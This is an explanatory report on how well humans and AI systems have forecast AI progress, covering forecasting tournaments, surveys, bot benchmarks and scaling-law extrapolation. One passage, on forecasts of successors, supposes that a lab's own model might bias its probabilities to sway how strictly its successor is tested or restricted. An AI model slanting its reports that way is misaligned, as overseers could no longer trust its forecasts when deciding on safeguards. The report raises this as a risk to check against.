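Since 2024, Metaculus has run a separate series of tests, now called FutureEval, that compares bots with professional forecasters chosen for their records on the platform. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 questions. Metaculus compared them with the ten bots that had done best on a different set of questions. It combined each group's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

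For a yes/no question that resolves yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. If the professionals forecast 80% and the bots 79%, the bots score −1.26. That is about the average result in spring 2026. The average a year earlier corresponds to the bots forecasting 65.5% when the professionals forecast 80%. Metaculus gives these results:

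| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The professionals still led in the spring, but chance could easily have produced a lead that small. They had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, they tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The bots did best on questions that asked for a number, scoring 3.47, and worse on yes/no questions, scoring −2.51, though these groups of questions are small.

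*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even narrower lead of 0.26 points for the professionals. The p-value of 0.935 implies an interval of roughly plus or minus six points, so either group could have been clearly better. Only four professionals now beat every bot. Bots also took first, second and fifth place in that summer's public Metaculus Cup, though a typical Cup has only about fifty questions.

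Metaculus's results are better evidence than ForecastBench's that AI systems match human forecasters, because on Metaculus both groups answered the same questions at nearly the same time. But the results cover only events that resolve within a few months, so a laboratory that needs two years to prepare for a capability can't assume that AI systems would match human forecasters that far ahead.

### People forecasting with a model's help

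An organisation can also give the model to its forecasters and let them decide the final probability. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues tested this with 991 people. Some could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo and instructed to follow superforecasters' methods. Others could consult a version instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

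Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved accuracy by 24–28% compared with the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately flawed assistant helped about as much as the good one. People may have benefited mainly from background facts or from having to explain their thinking, and may have ignored some of the bad advice. One unusual question also strongly affected the comparison between the two assistants.

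The trial is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 Turbo was much less accurate than the best forecasters, so people had good reason to overrule it. If a system is as accurate as the professionals, a hurried engineer who adjusts its forecast could easily make it worse. A new trial would have to compare forecasts from people with the system's help, people alone, the system alone, and a simple average of the last two.

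Some evidence suggests that such an average could work. Alur and colleagues compared their system's forecasts with prediction-market prices on 1,610 questions. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two beat the market alone, so the system's forecasts evidently reflected something that traders had missed or underweighted. A laboratory could likewise combine its staff's median forecast with an AI system's, recording the staff forecast before anyone sees the system's answer so that the two stay independent.

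Combining AI and crowd forecasts will add less if the AI system relies on the crowd. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

### Questions about AI itself

None of these scores shows how well AI systems forecast AI capabilities. Metaculus includes questions about AI but breaks the results down by question format, and ForecastBench separates market questions from dataset questions. Some of the questions about AI also aren't about capabilities, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March and whether the US government would class Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

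Accuracy may be lower on AI capabilities. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year (the next section covers the human record). For example, it cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) that year.

The failures may be weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they look, because they are correlated. If ten events are independent and each has a 5% chance, three or more of them will happen only about 1% of the time. If all ten depend on the same burst of progress, they could all happen 5% of the time. Several years of errors in the same direction are harder to explain this way, though, and suggest a bias.

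The bots' instructions could add to that bias. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice about elections and wars, but it could push every bot towards the same underestimate of AI capabilities. Asking a bot to assume rapid progress doesn't fix this. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that the AI then raises its estimates on all AI questions without working out what that assumption implies.

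Laboratories also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a model will pass the cyber test if they train it with ten times as much computing power. In the institute's tests in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts who spoke to the blog thought the systems were still behind superforecasters but would gradually improve.

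A laboratory can run its own test without waiting for a public benchmark. Before each model's evaluation, it can give an AI forecaster the same questions as its staff, record both sets of answers, and score them when the results come in. Old evaluations are less suitable because later models' training data may include information about them.

### Shared errors and forecasts of successors

Running the same model many times can create a false impression of agreement. Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of the noise that is independent between them. If Yuan and colleagues' ten-run improvement of 6.6% came entirely from reducing this noise, the noise made up about 7.3% of the original Brier score, and any number of further runs could remove less than another 1%. The rest of the score comes from uncertainty in the events and from errors that the runs share. Averaging does not remove these shared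 errors, just as it does not remove errors shared by a human group.

A laboratory that buys forecasts from several companies could get many of the same errors from each, because the companies may use similar models. Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring tournament, and the ten most successful outside teams that replied all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in the same series. Nine of them used GPT-5.4. Using more bots does not solve the problem by itself, since the combined forecast of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals. It makes more sense to combine a few good systems that tend to make different mistakes. The maker of the best open-source bot in the spring tournament included xAI's Grok for this reason.

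If a developer asks its own model to forecast the model's successors, the training that makes the model cautious or polite about the company's products may also affect its probabilities. The company could also use the forecast to decide how strictly to test or restrict the next model, so any preference the current model has about that outcome could influence its answer. In the earlier example, a forecast of 8% instead of 12% would stop the laboratory from building the safeguards. The laboratory would need about 400 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting an error of that size.

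A rival's model would be a more independent check, but using it could mean sending confidential test results to the rival's servers. A model with openly available weights avoids that risk because it can run on the laboratory's own computers, but it is somewhat less accurate. If the open model gives a much higher probability than the in-house model from the same evidence, staff should read both models' explanations before relying on the lower figure.

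## How accurate past forecasts of AI progress have been

Researchers have only a few years of scored forecasts about AI. In most of these records, forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve on benchmarks. They also overestimated some other kinds of progress. A few of the best-known misses look smaller given how the questions were scored.

### Early benchmark forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best benchmark scores for each June from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model at the time scored about 7%, their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. The best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, the exam-style test, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Steinhardt added his own forecasts for June 2023, and by his assessment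 he and the Metaculus crowd were well calibrated, while the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

In 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously, and a member of the funder's staff checked how accurate the crowd's forecasts had been.

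Across all 69 questions, the crowd had no bias towards fast or slow progress, because its underestimates of benchmark scores cancelled out its overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the overestimates were for poor measures of AI progress. One of the computing measures was the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers published in six months depends heavily on conference deadlines.

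Metaculus used a logarithmic score. Higher is better, and a forecaster who spread her probability evenly over the whole range would score zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of its forecasts did no better than an even spread. An earlier Metaculus series on AI, which included top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on its 11 resolved numerical questions. The later questions may have been harder or, despite the prize money, attracted less careful forecasters.

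Some forecasts missed because they stayed too close to the current record. On one benchmark question, the crowd put half of its probability between 58.94 and 59.01. The result was 60.5, which was unsurprising given the trend of the previous few years. When months pass without a new record, forecasters can mistake the gap between announcements for a halt in progress.

The forecasts' accuracy did not clearly fall with longer question horizons, at least up to about two years, or rise with larger crowds. The crowds had 25 to 100 members, and by Page's formula 25 people already remove 96% of the independent error, so adding more people could reduce it only slightly further.

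### A tournament built around persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022 to change each other's minds. Williams, who wrote up the questions on biological risk with the organisers, reports that the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. This looks like a mistake, because Williams also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey.

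Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, which discussed the questions and made a team forecast. Each team also wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median, the arguments for higher and lower figures, and its main disagreements. The organisers offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast.

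Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, despite these incentives. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

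The format probably made persuasion harder too, judging by participants' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten most of his reasoning. His dozen teammates mostly used anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements that the group could not settle in comment threads. According to a third, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Laboratory staff who can talk in person might change their forecasts more, although the smaller adversarial collaboration that followed also failed to bring the two sides together.

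*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, on one question about the date of AGI, the standard deviation of forecasts fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among domain experts between the start and the end. A few experts moving to very distant dates could have caused the whole increase, so it doesn't show that discussion divided most of them.

In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. Experienced forecasters are presumably less sensitive to the format, but a laboratory that asks its staff about very unlikely capabilities could ask for both and check whether the answers match.

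### Results from the tournament

Four of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 concerned the performance of AI systems. For these, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
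| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

These differences could have changed decisions. Suppose a laboratory was deciding whether to prepare for each of the four outcomes, with the costs in the earlier example, where safeguards are worth building above a probability of 10%. It would have prepared for one outcome if it had followed the superforecasters and for three if it had followed the experts. Neither group's forecasts would have led it to prepare for the Olympiad outcome.

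The benchmark figures in the table appear to be the forecast chances of a score at least as high as the one models reached. Nobody chose that score in advance, so it would be wrong to read the table as four failed yes/no forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see results in the top 10% of her range 10% of the time and in the top quarter 25% of the time, so over many questions her figures in such a table should average about 50%.

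If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get an average of 9.7% or lower about 0.1% of the time, and 24.6% or lower about 4% of the time. But better language models raised all four results. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would count as a single outcome, and the chances would be about 10% and 25%. The superforecasters' average of 9.7% still suggests that they expected too little progress, while the experts' average of 24.6% is compatible with good calibration and one period of fast progress.

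Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. The experts' advantage on AI may have disappeared in the overall results because forecasters underestimated progress on AI but overestimated it on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts were again further off. Experts who expect more change than superforecasters will look more accurate than them when a field speeds up and less accurate when it stalls.

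Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

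The tournament is also a poor test of what machine-learning researchers know. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey recalls noticing nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise among the small fraction of participants he met. The organisers recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI. So some of the experts' advantage on the AI questions could come from expecting fast progress in general. Engineers at a leading laboratory might forecast better, or they might share blind spots that outsiders lack.

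### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest invited people to forecast how AI would progress during 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents, most of whom came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. This table uses the best scores known after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
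|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
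| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no change. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, they were off by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for repeating the starting values. The tournament's participants had struggled to beat the no-change rule, but little changed on many of their questions. When scores double in a year, almost any method beats assuming no change, so a method for forecasting AI should have to beat extrapolating the trend.

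Some of the matches between forecast and outcome are less exact than they look. RE-Bench scores the starting code as 0 and a human expert baseline as 1. The outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error.

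The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may be partly due to faults in the test. Some respondents argued that a benchmark that had passed 70% would soon reach its ceiling, which they put near 90%. Epoch AI agreed and was puzzled that scores stopped near 80%. It doubted that faulty questions were to blame, because an estimated 5–10% of questions were faulty. But in February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. These make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly, without having seen the expected answers in training, would therefore score at most about 84%, so 88% was barely attainable.

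The forecasts for Cybench were the least accurate among the benchmarks. Judging by the few dozen explanations that respondents gave, some thought the tasks were hard and did not look at how fast scores had been rising. Others expected developers not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. These respondents were forecasting both what models could do and what companies would publish. A laboratory that wants to know about rivals' undisclosed capabilities should ask forecasters about those separately from published scores.

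The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Respondents started from $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from a base of $6.4 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the gap in dollars. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, while many respondents expected two- or threefold growth to continue.

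These forecasters expected fast progress, and half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Yet their forecasts were too low for revenue and for scores on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for public concern about AI, which barely rose. People who are optimistic about the technology can evidently err in either direction on a particular question.

### Risk levels and biological risk

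The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. Many developers use such levels to decide which safeguards a model requires. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise in cybersecurity risk, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and 65% for the risk from models acting autonomously. All three rose. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.1225, with a mean of 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

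Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have scored this badly. If 60%, 30% and 65% were the correct probabilities and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of scoring 0.2575 or worse. The outcomes are probably linked, because one strong model can raise several levels at once and the same company makes every decision. If they were linked as tightly as those probabilities allow, that chance would rise to 65%. The three questions therefore can't show whether the respondents had any skill.

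Basing a forecast on a company's own rules is awkward. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. A company may also assign a model a higher level as a precaution, before it knows whether the model has met the threshold.

The 30% forecast failed because many respondents thought models would not help people with only basic training very much. OpenAI's "high" level required a model either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to give meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents explained why a new kind of threat was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but the second condition was enough on its own for the level to rise. When a question can resolve yes in two ways, a forecaster should estimate the probability of each before combining them.

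The Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar error earlier in 2025, when it surveyed 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect a model to do this before 2030. Tests that spring suggested that OpenAI's o3 already had, which would make the annual risk five times higher by the experts' own estimates.

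The missed forecast concerned a written test, so Epoch AI goes a little further than the evidence when it says the study shows that both groups drastically underestimated how much models could help. Someone who receives correct advice about a failed experiment still needs materials, practice and time. The result is a reason to test models earlier for dangerous biological knowledge, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong about how often such knowledge would lead to an epidemic.

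### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most of these exercises surveyed people only once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* describes a project that surveys the same people every month for three years, so that researchers can see who was right and who changed their mind. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

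In late 2025, a Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast the best score AI models would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

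A reader of the post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The new model therefore raised the number of problems solved by at least one model only from three to five.

With so few problems, luck has a large effect on scores. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would get at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models each took a test of this size and their luck was independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one scored 33% or more. The question resolves on the highest score, which favours lucky results. The experts' error about ability is therefore smaller than it seems, but they were forecasting the highest score and should have allowed for luck. A quarter of the superforecasters expected much more, predicting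 at least 60% by 2030.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast how METR's time horizons would grow in the near term, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Those forecasts may be hard to score. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best model had already reached about that length. It might therefore be impossible to tell whether a forecast of 20 hours or one of 60 was more accurate.

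The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale of historical technologies. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which brought the two groups closer together. One rise could be a sensible response to news. But if the average keeps rising every year, the panel could have predicted these changes and should have made them sooner. Repeated surveys can reveal this bias before 2040.

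One of the panel's early questions also showed how easily a reader can misinterpret a forecast. It asked what share of panellists would later judge that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as probabilities of the three scenarios, then corrected its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for rapid despite giving it a probability of zero.

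The panel's record is not yet long enough to rank its members, because many of its questions resolve at the end of 2026, 2030 or 2040. A useful number of short-range forecasts can be scored at the end of 2026.

### Trends, baselines and the choice of forecaster

The AI Digest results show that a laboratory would achieve little by adding a fixed amount to every benchmark forecast, because the errors differed too much between benchmarks. On the four percentage benchmarks, outcomes exceeded the median forecasts by an average of 6.6 points. Adding 6.6 points to every forecast would have reduced the average miss only from 10.1 to 9.8 points, even though the correction comes from the same four results. It would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but made those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath worse.

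Looking at the trend for each benchmark would probably have helped more. The trend rule did at least as well as the crowd in the persuasion tournament, and neglecting the trend was one reason for the misses on Cybench and on the Metaculus question about a benchmark record. But people who followed the trend underestimated revenue, which grew faster than it had before, and a trend can't continue on a benchmark close to its ceiling. A forecaster can start from the trend and then say what would make the next year different.

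That estimate is unreliable if its latest data point is out of date. Besides the revenue figure, the AI Digest survey first gave respondents an outdated score of 55% for SWE-bench Verified, when o3 had already reached 71.7%. The organisers corrected the score several weeks later, after some respondents had already reasoned from the old one. Laboratory staff can avoid this problem for their own models, since they see results before the public does. But they may be months behind on a rival's unreleased model, so a forecast about the whole industry should allow for progress that has not been made public.

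Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast benchmark scores more accurately than developments in the wider world, but this may not be a general rule. The survey had only two questions about the wider world, and respondents were too low on one and too high on the other. In 2022, forecasters had predicted benchmark scores poorly. Respondents in 2025 had years of published benchmark scores, but few figures on company revenue and almost none on what drives public concern. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on real-world effects. A company that wants to forecast what share of its support requests AI will handle next year could start by recording that share every month.

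There is less evidence on which forecasters to ask. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI progress that occurred by 2025, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the AI specialists among the experts generally expected capabilities somewhat sooner than other participants did. In the monthly panel, experts and superforecasters mostly agree, and when they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress. This tendency has helped the experts' accuracy while progress has been fast, but it would hurt their accuracy if progress slowed, as it did for the experts who forecast hydrogen prices.

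In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 gave higher one-year benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are a poor guide to when machines will replace workers. A manager who picks forecasters for next quarter's tests should therefore judge them by their accuracy on last quarter's tests and ignore their views on AGI.

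## Predicting a model from smaller models and from trend lines

A forecaster who starts from a trend has to decide which results to fit it to and how far to extend it. Before paying for a large training run, AI laboratories can train several small models in the same way and extrapolate from those. Outsiders usually have to extrapolate from models that companies have already released.

### From small models to a large one

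A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its compute (the amount of calculation used in training), its data or its size. Suppose a laboratory wants to predict, before training a large model, what share of its intrusion exercises the model will solve.

1. It trains three small models with the method it plans to use for the large one, giving them 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. It then measures how badly each predicts text that it has not seen.
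2. It fits a curve to the results. Here the curve is error = 1.7 + *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is compute. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because text is partly unpredictable.
3. It puts the large model's planned compute, 1,000 units, into the formula and gets an error of 2.408.
4. It converts error into accuracy on the exercises with a second, S-shaped curve, which it fits to models whose error and accuracy it already knows. Here accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(20(error − 2.40))).

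| Compute | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.591 | 2% |
| 100 | 2.494 | 13% |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 2.408 | 46% |

Between 100 and 1,000 units, the error falls by only 0.086 but accuracy more than triples. Because accuracy changes so steeply with error, a small mistake in predicting the error causes a large mistake in predicting accuracy. If the large model's error turns out to be 0.05 (2%) lower than predicted, its accuracy will be 70% instead of 46%.

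The prediction also depends on the choice of curve. Suppose the laboratory left out the floor and assumed that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. A curve drawn through the results at 1 and 100 units would then miss the result at 10 units by only 0.004, so the laboratory would have little reason to reject it based on the small models. This curve would predict an accuracy of 51% for the large model.

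### What OpenAI and Meta predicted in advance

OpenAI tried this on GPT-4, released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted a curve with a floor to models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using partial results from the run, and checked it on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very close, though the report shows this in a chart and gives no figure for the error.

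OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. It extrapolated directly from the pass rates of models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, without converting error to accuracy. It averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, which makes a rise from 0.1% to 1% count as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. Early progress on hard problems therefore shows up in the trend.

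The company registered these predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

Very low pass rates are hard to estimate, so OpenAI fitted its curve only to problems that every model had solved at least once. If a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. This is a serious limit for safety work, because the intrusion exercises that most worry a laboratory may be ones that no small model has solved.

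Some trends also reverse. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them, so a forecaster who had extended the trend would have got the direction wrong.

Meta used two curves, as in the invented example, to forecast benchmark scores for its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained small models with up to 10²² arithmetic operations each. The large model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is 3,800 times that maximum. One curve related training compute to the probability that a model gave to the correct answers on a benchmark. The other curve, which was S-shaped, related that probability to accuracy.

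To fit the S-shaped curve, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which it had trained with more compute than the small models. This presumably helped because the older models had higher scores, so Meta did not have to guess the upper part of the curve. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, was only slightly too low. Meta reported this comparison only for that benchmark, so readers can't tell from its report how often the method fails.

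### Later work on task scores, agents and rare behaviours

Scores on multiple-choice tests like ARC Challenge are hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 35%. A larger model may raise the right answer to 34%. It will answer correctly if the wrong answer falls to 33%, but not if it rises to 36%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

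Successes like Meta's may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on predicting task performance from training error. They found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, even allowing for a mathematical transformation of the scores. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment's set-up could change the trend completely.

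Researchers have tried several ways around this. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups test questions by difficulty, drops the groups that show no regular trend, extrapolates each of the others separately and uses the results to estimate the score on the full test. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the length of the text a model has to read as a variable. Its predictions stayed accurate for models left out of the fitting, across a thousandfold range of compute.

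*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of fitting a chosen formula, to predict how a model's accuracy curve will continue from earlier results. The network uses the model's error on individual pieces of text as well as the average error. On 66 tasks, its predictions missed by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped scaling law. That is accurate enough for planning, but the average can hide a large miss on the one task a laboratory cares about. The network was also trained on data from openly available models, so a new training method at a leading laboratory could produce models unlike those in its training data.

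Forecasts are even more uncertain for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the best benchmark score, each starting from either training compute or release date. Some predicted the score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, either Elo (a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers) or PC-1 (the single combination of benchmark scores that best separates strong models from weak ones).

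To test the six methods, the researchers sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical miss in percentage points (the root mean squared error) for the best models in each period:

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
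|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute whenever the method included a measure of general ability, possibly because a date also reflects improvements in training methods. But there were few leading models to predict and some test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence about errors a year ahead. These tests also used ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. The results of the later agent forecasts are at the end of this section.

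Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, now needs its own scaling laws. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the pass rate and finds it much more stable than a power law, the usual curve for ordinary training. It measures the pass rate on problems similar to the training problems, where performance is easier to predict than on unfamiliar work.

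*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-shaped curve and a straight line both fitted the observed training well when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Two such fits can give very different predictions at higher compute. For example, if a model's pass rate is 27% after 1 unit of compute, 40% after 2 and 53% after 4, a straight line adds 13 points per doubling and predicts 92% after 32 units. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 80% passes through the same three results but predicts 75%.

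Only further training can show which curve is right. The paper fitted its curves to the first 200 training steps and extended them to step 350, less than twice as far. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) checked its predictions at 10 to 100 times the compute used for fitting, and criticises earlier studies for not testing theirs. It covers reinforcement learning in general, so its results may not apply to language models.

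A developer may also need to forecast what an existing model will do when millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, then study how the highest of those probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the highest is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million queries will have a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, although the developer may never have seen one in testing. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

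### Thresholds, new methods and extra attempts

Safety decisions often depend on whether a model passes a threshold, which magnifies forecasting errors again. The laboratory's cyber test requires a model to solve 20 of the 40 exercises. If the exercises are independent and equally hard, a model with the predicted accuracy of 46% has about a 36% chance of passing. If the model's error is 0.05 lower than predicted, its accuracy will be 70% and it will almost certainly pass. If its error is 0.05 higher, its accuracy will be 24% and it will almost certainly fail.

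The laboratory should therefore carry its uncertainty through the calculation. If the three errors are equally likely, the chance of passing is about 45%, the average of the three results. A forecaster who used only the central prediction would say 36%, and one who concluded that "the model will solve 46% of the exercises, so it will fail" would miss the danger altogether.

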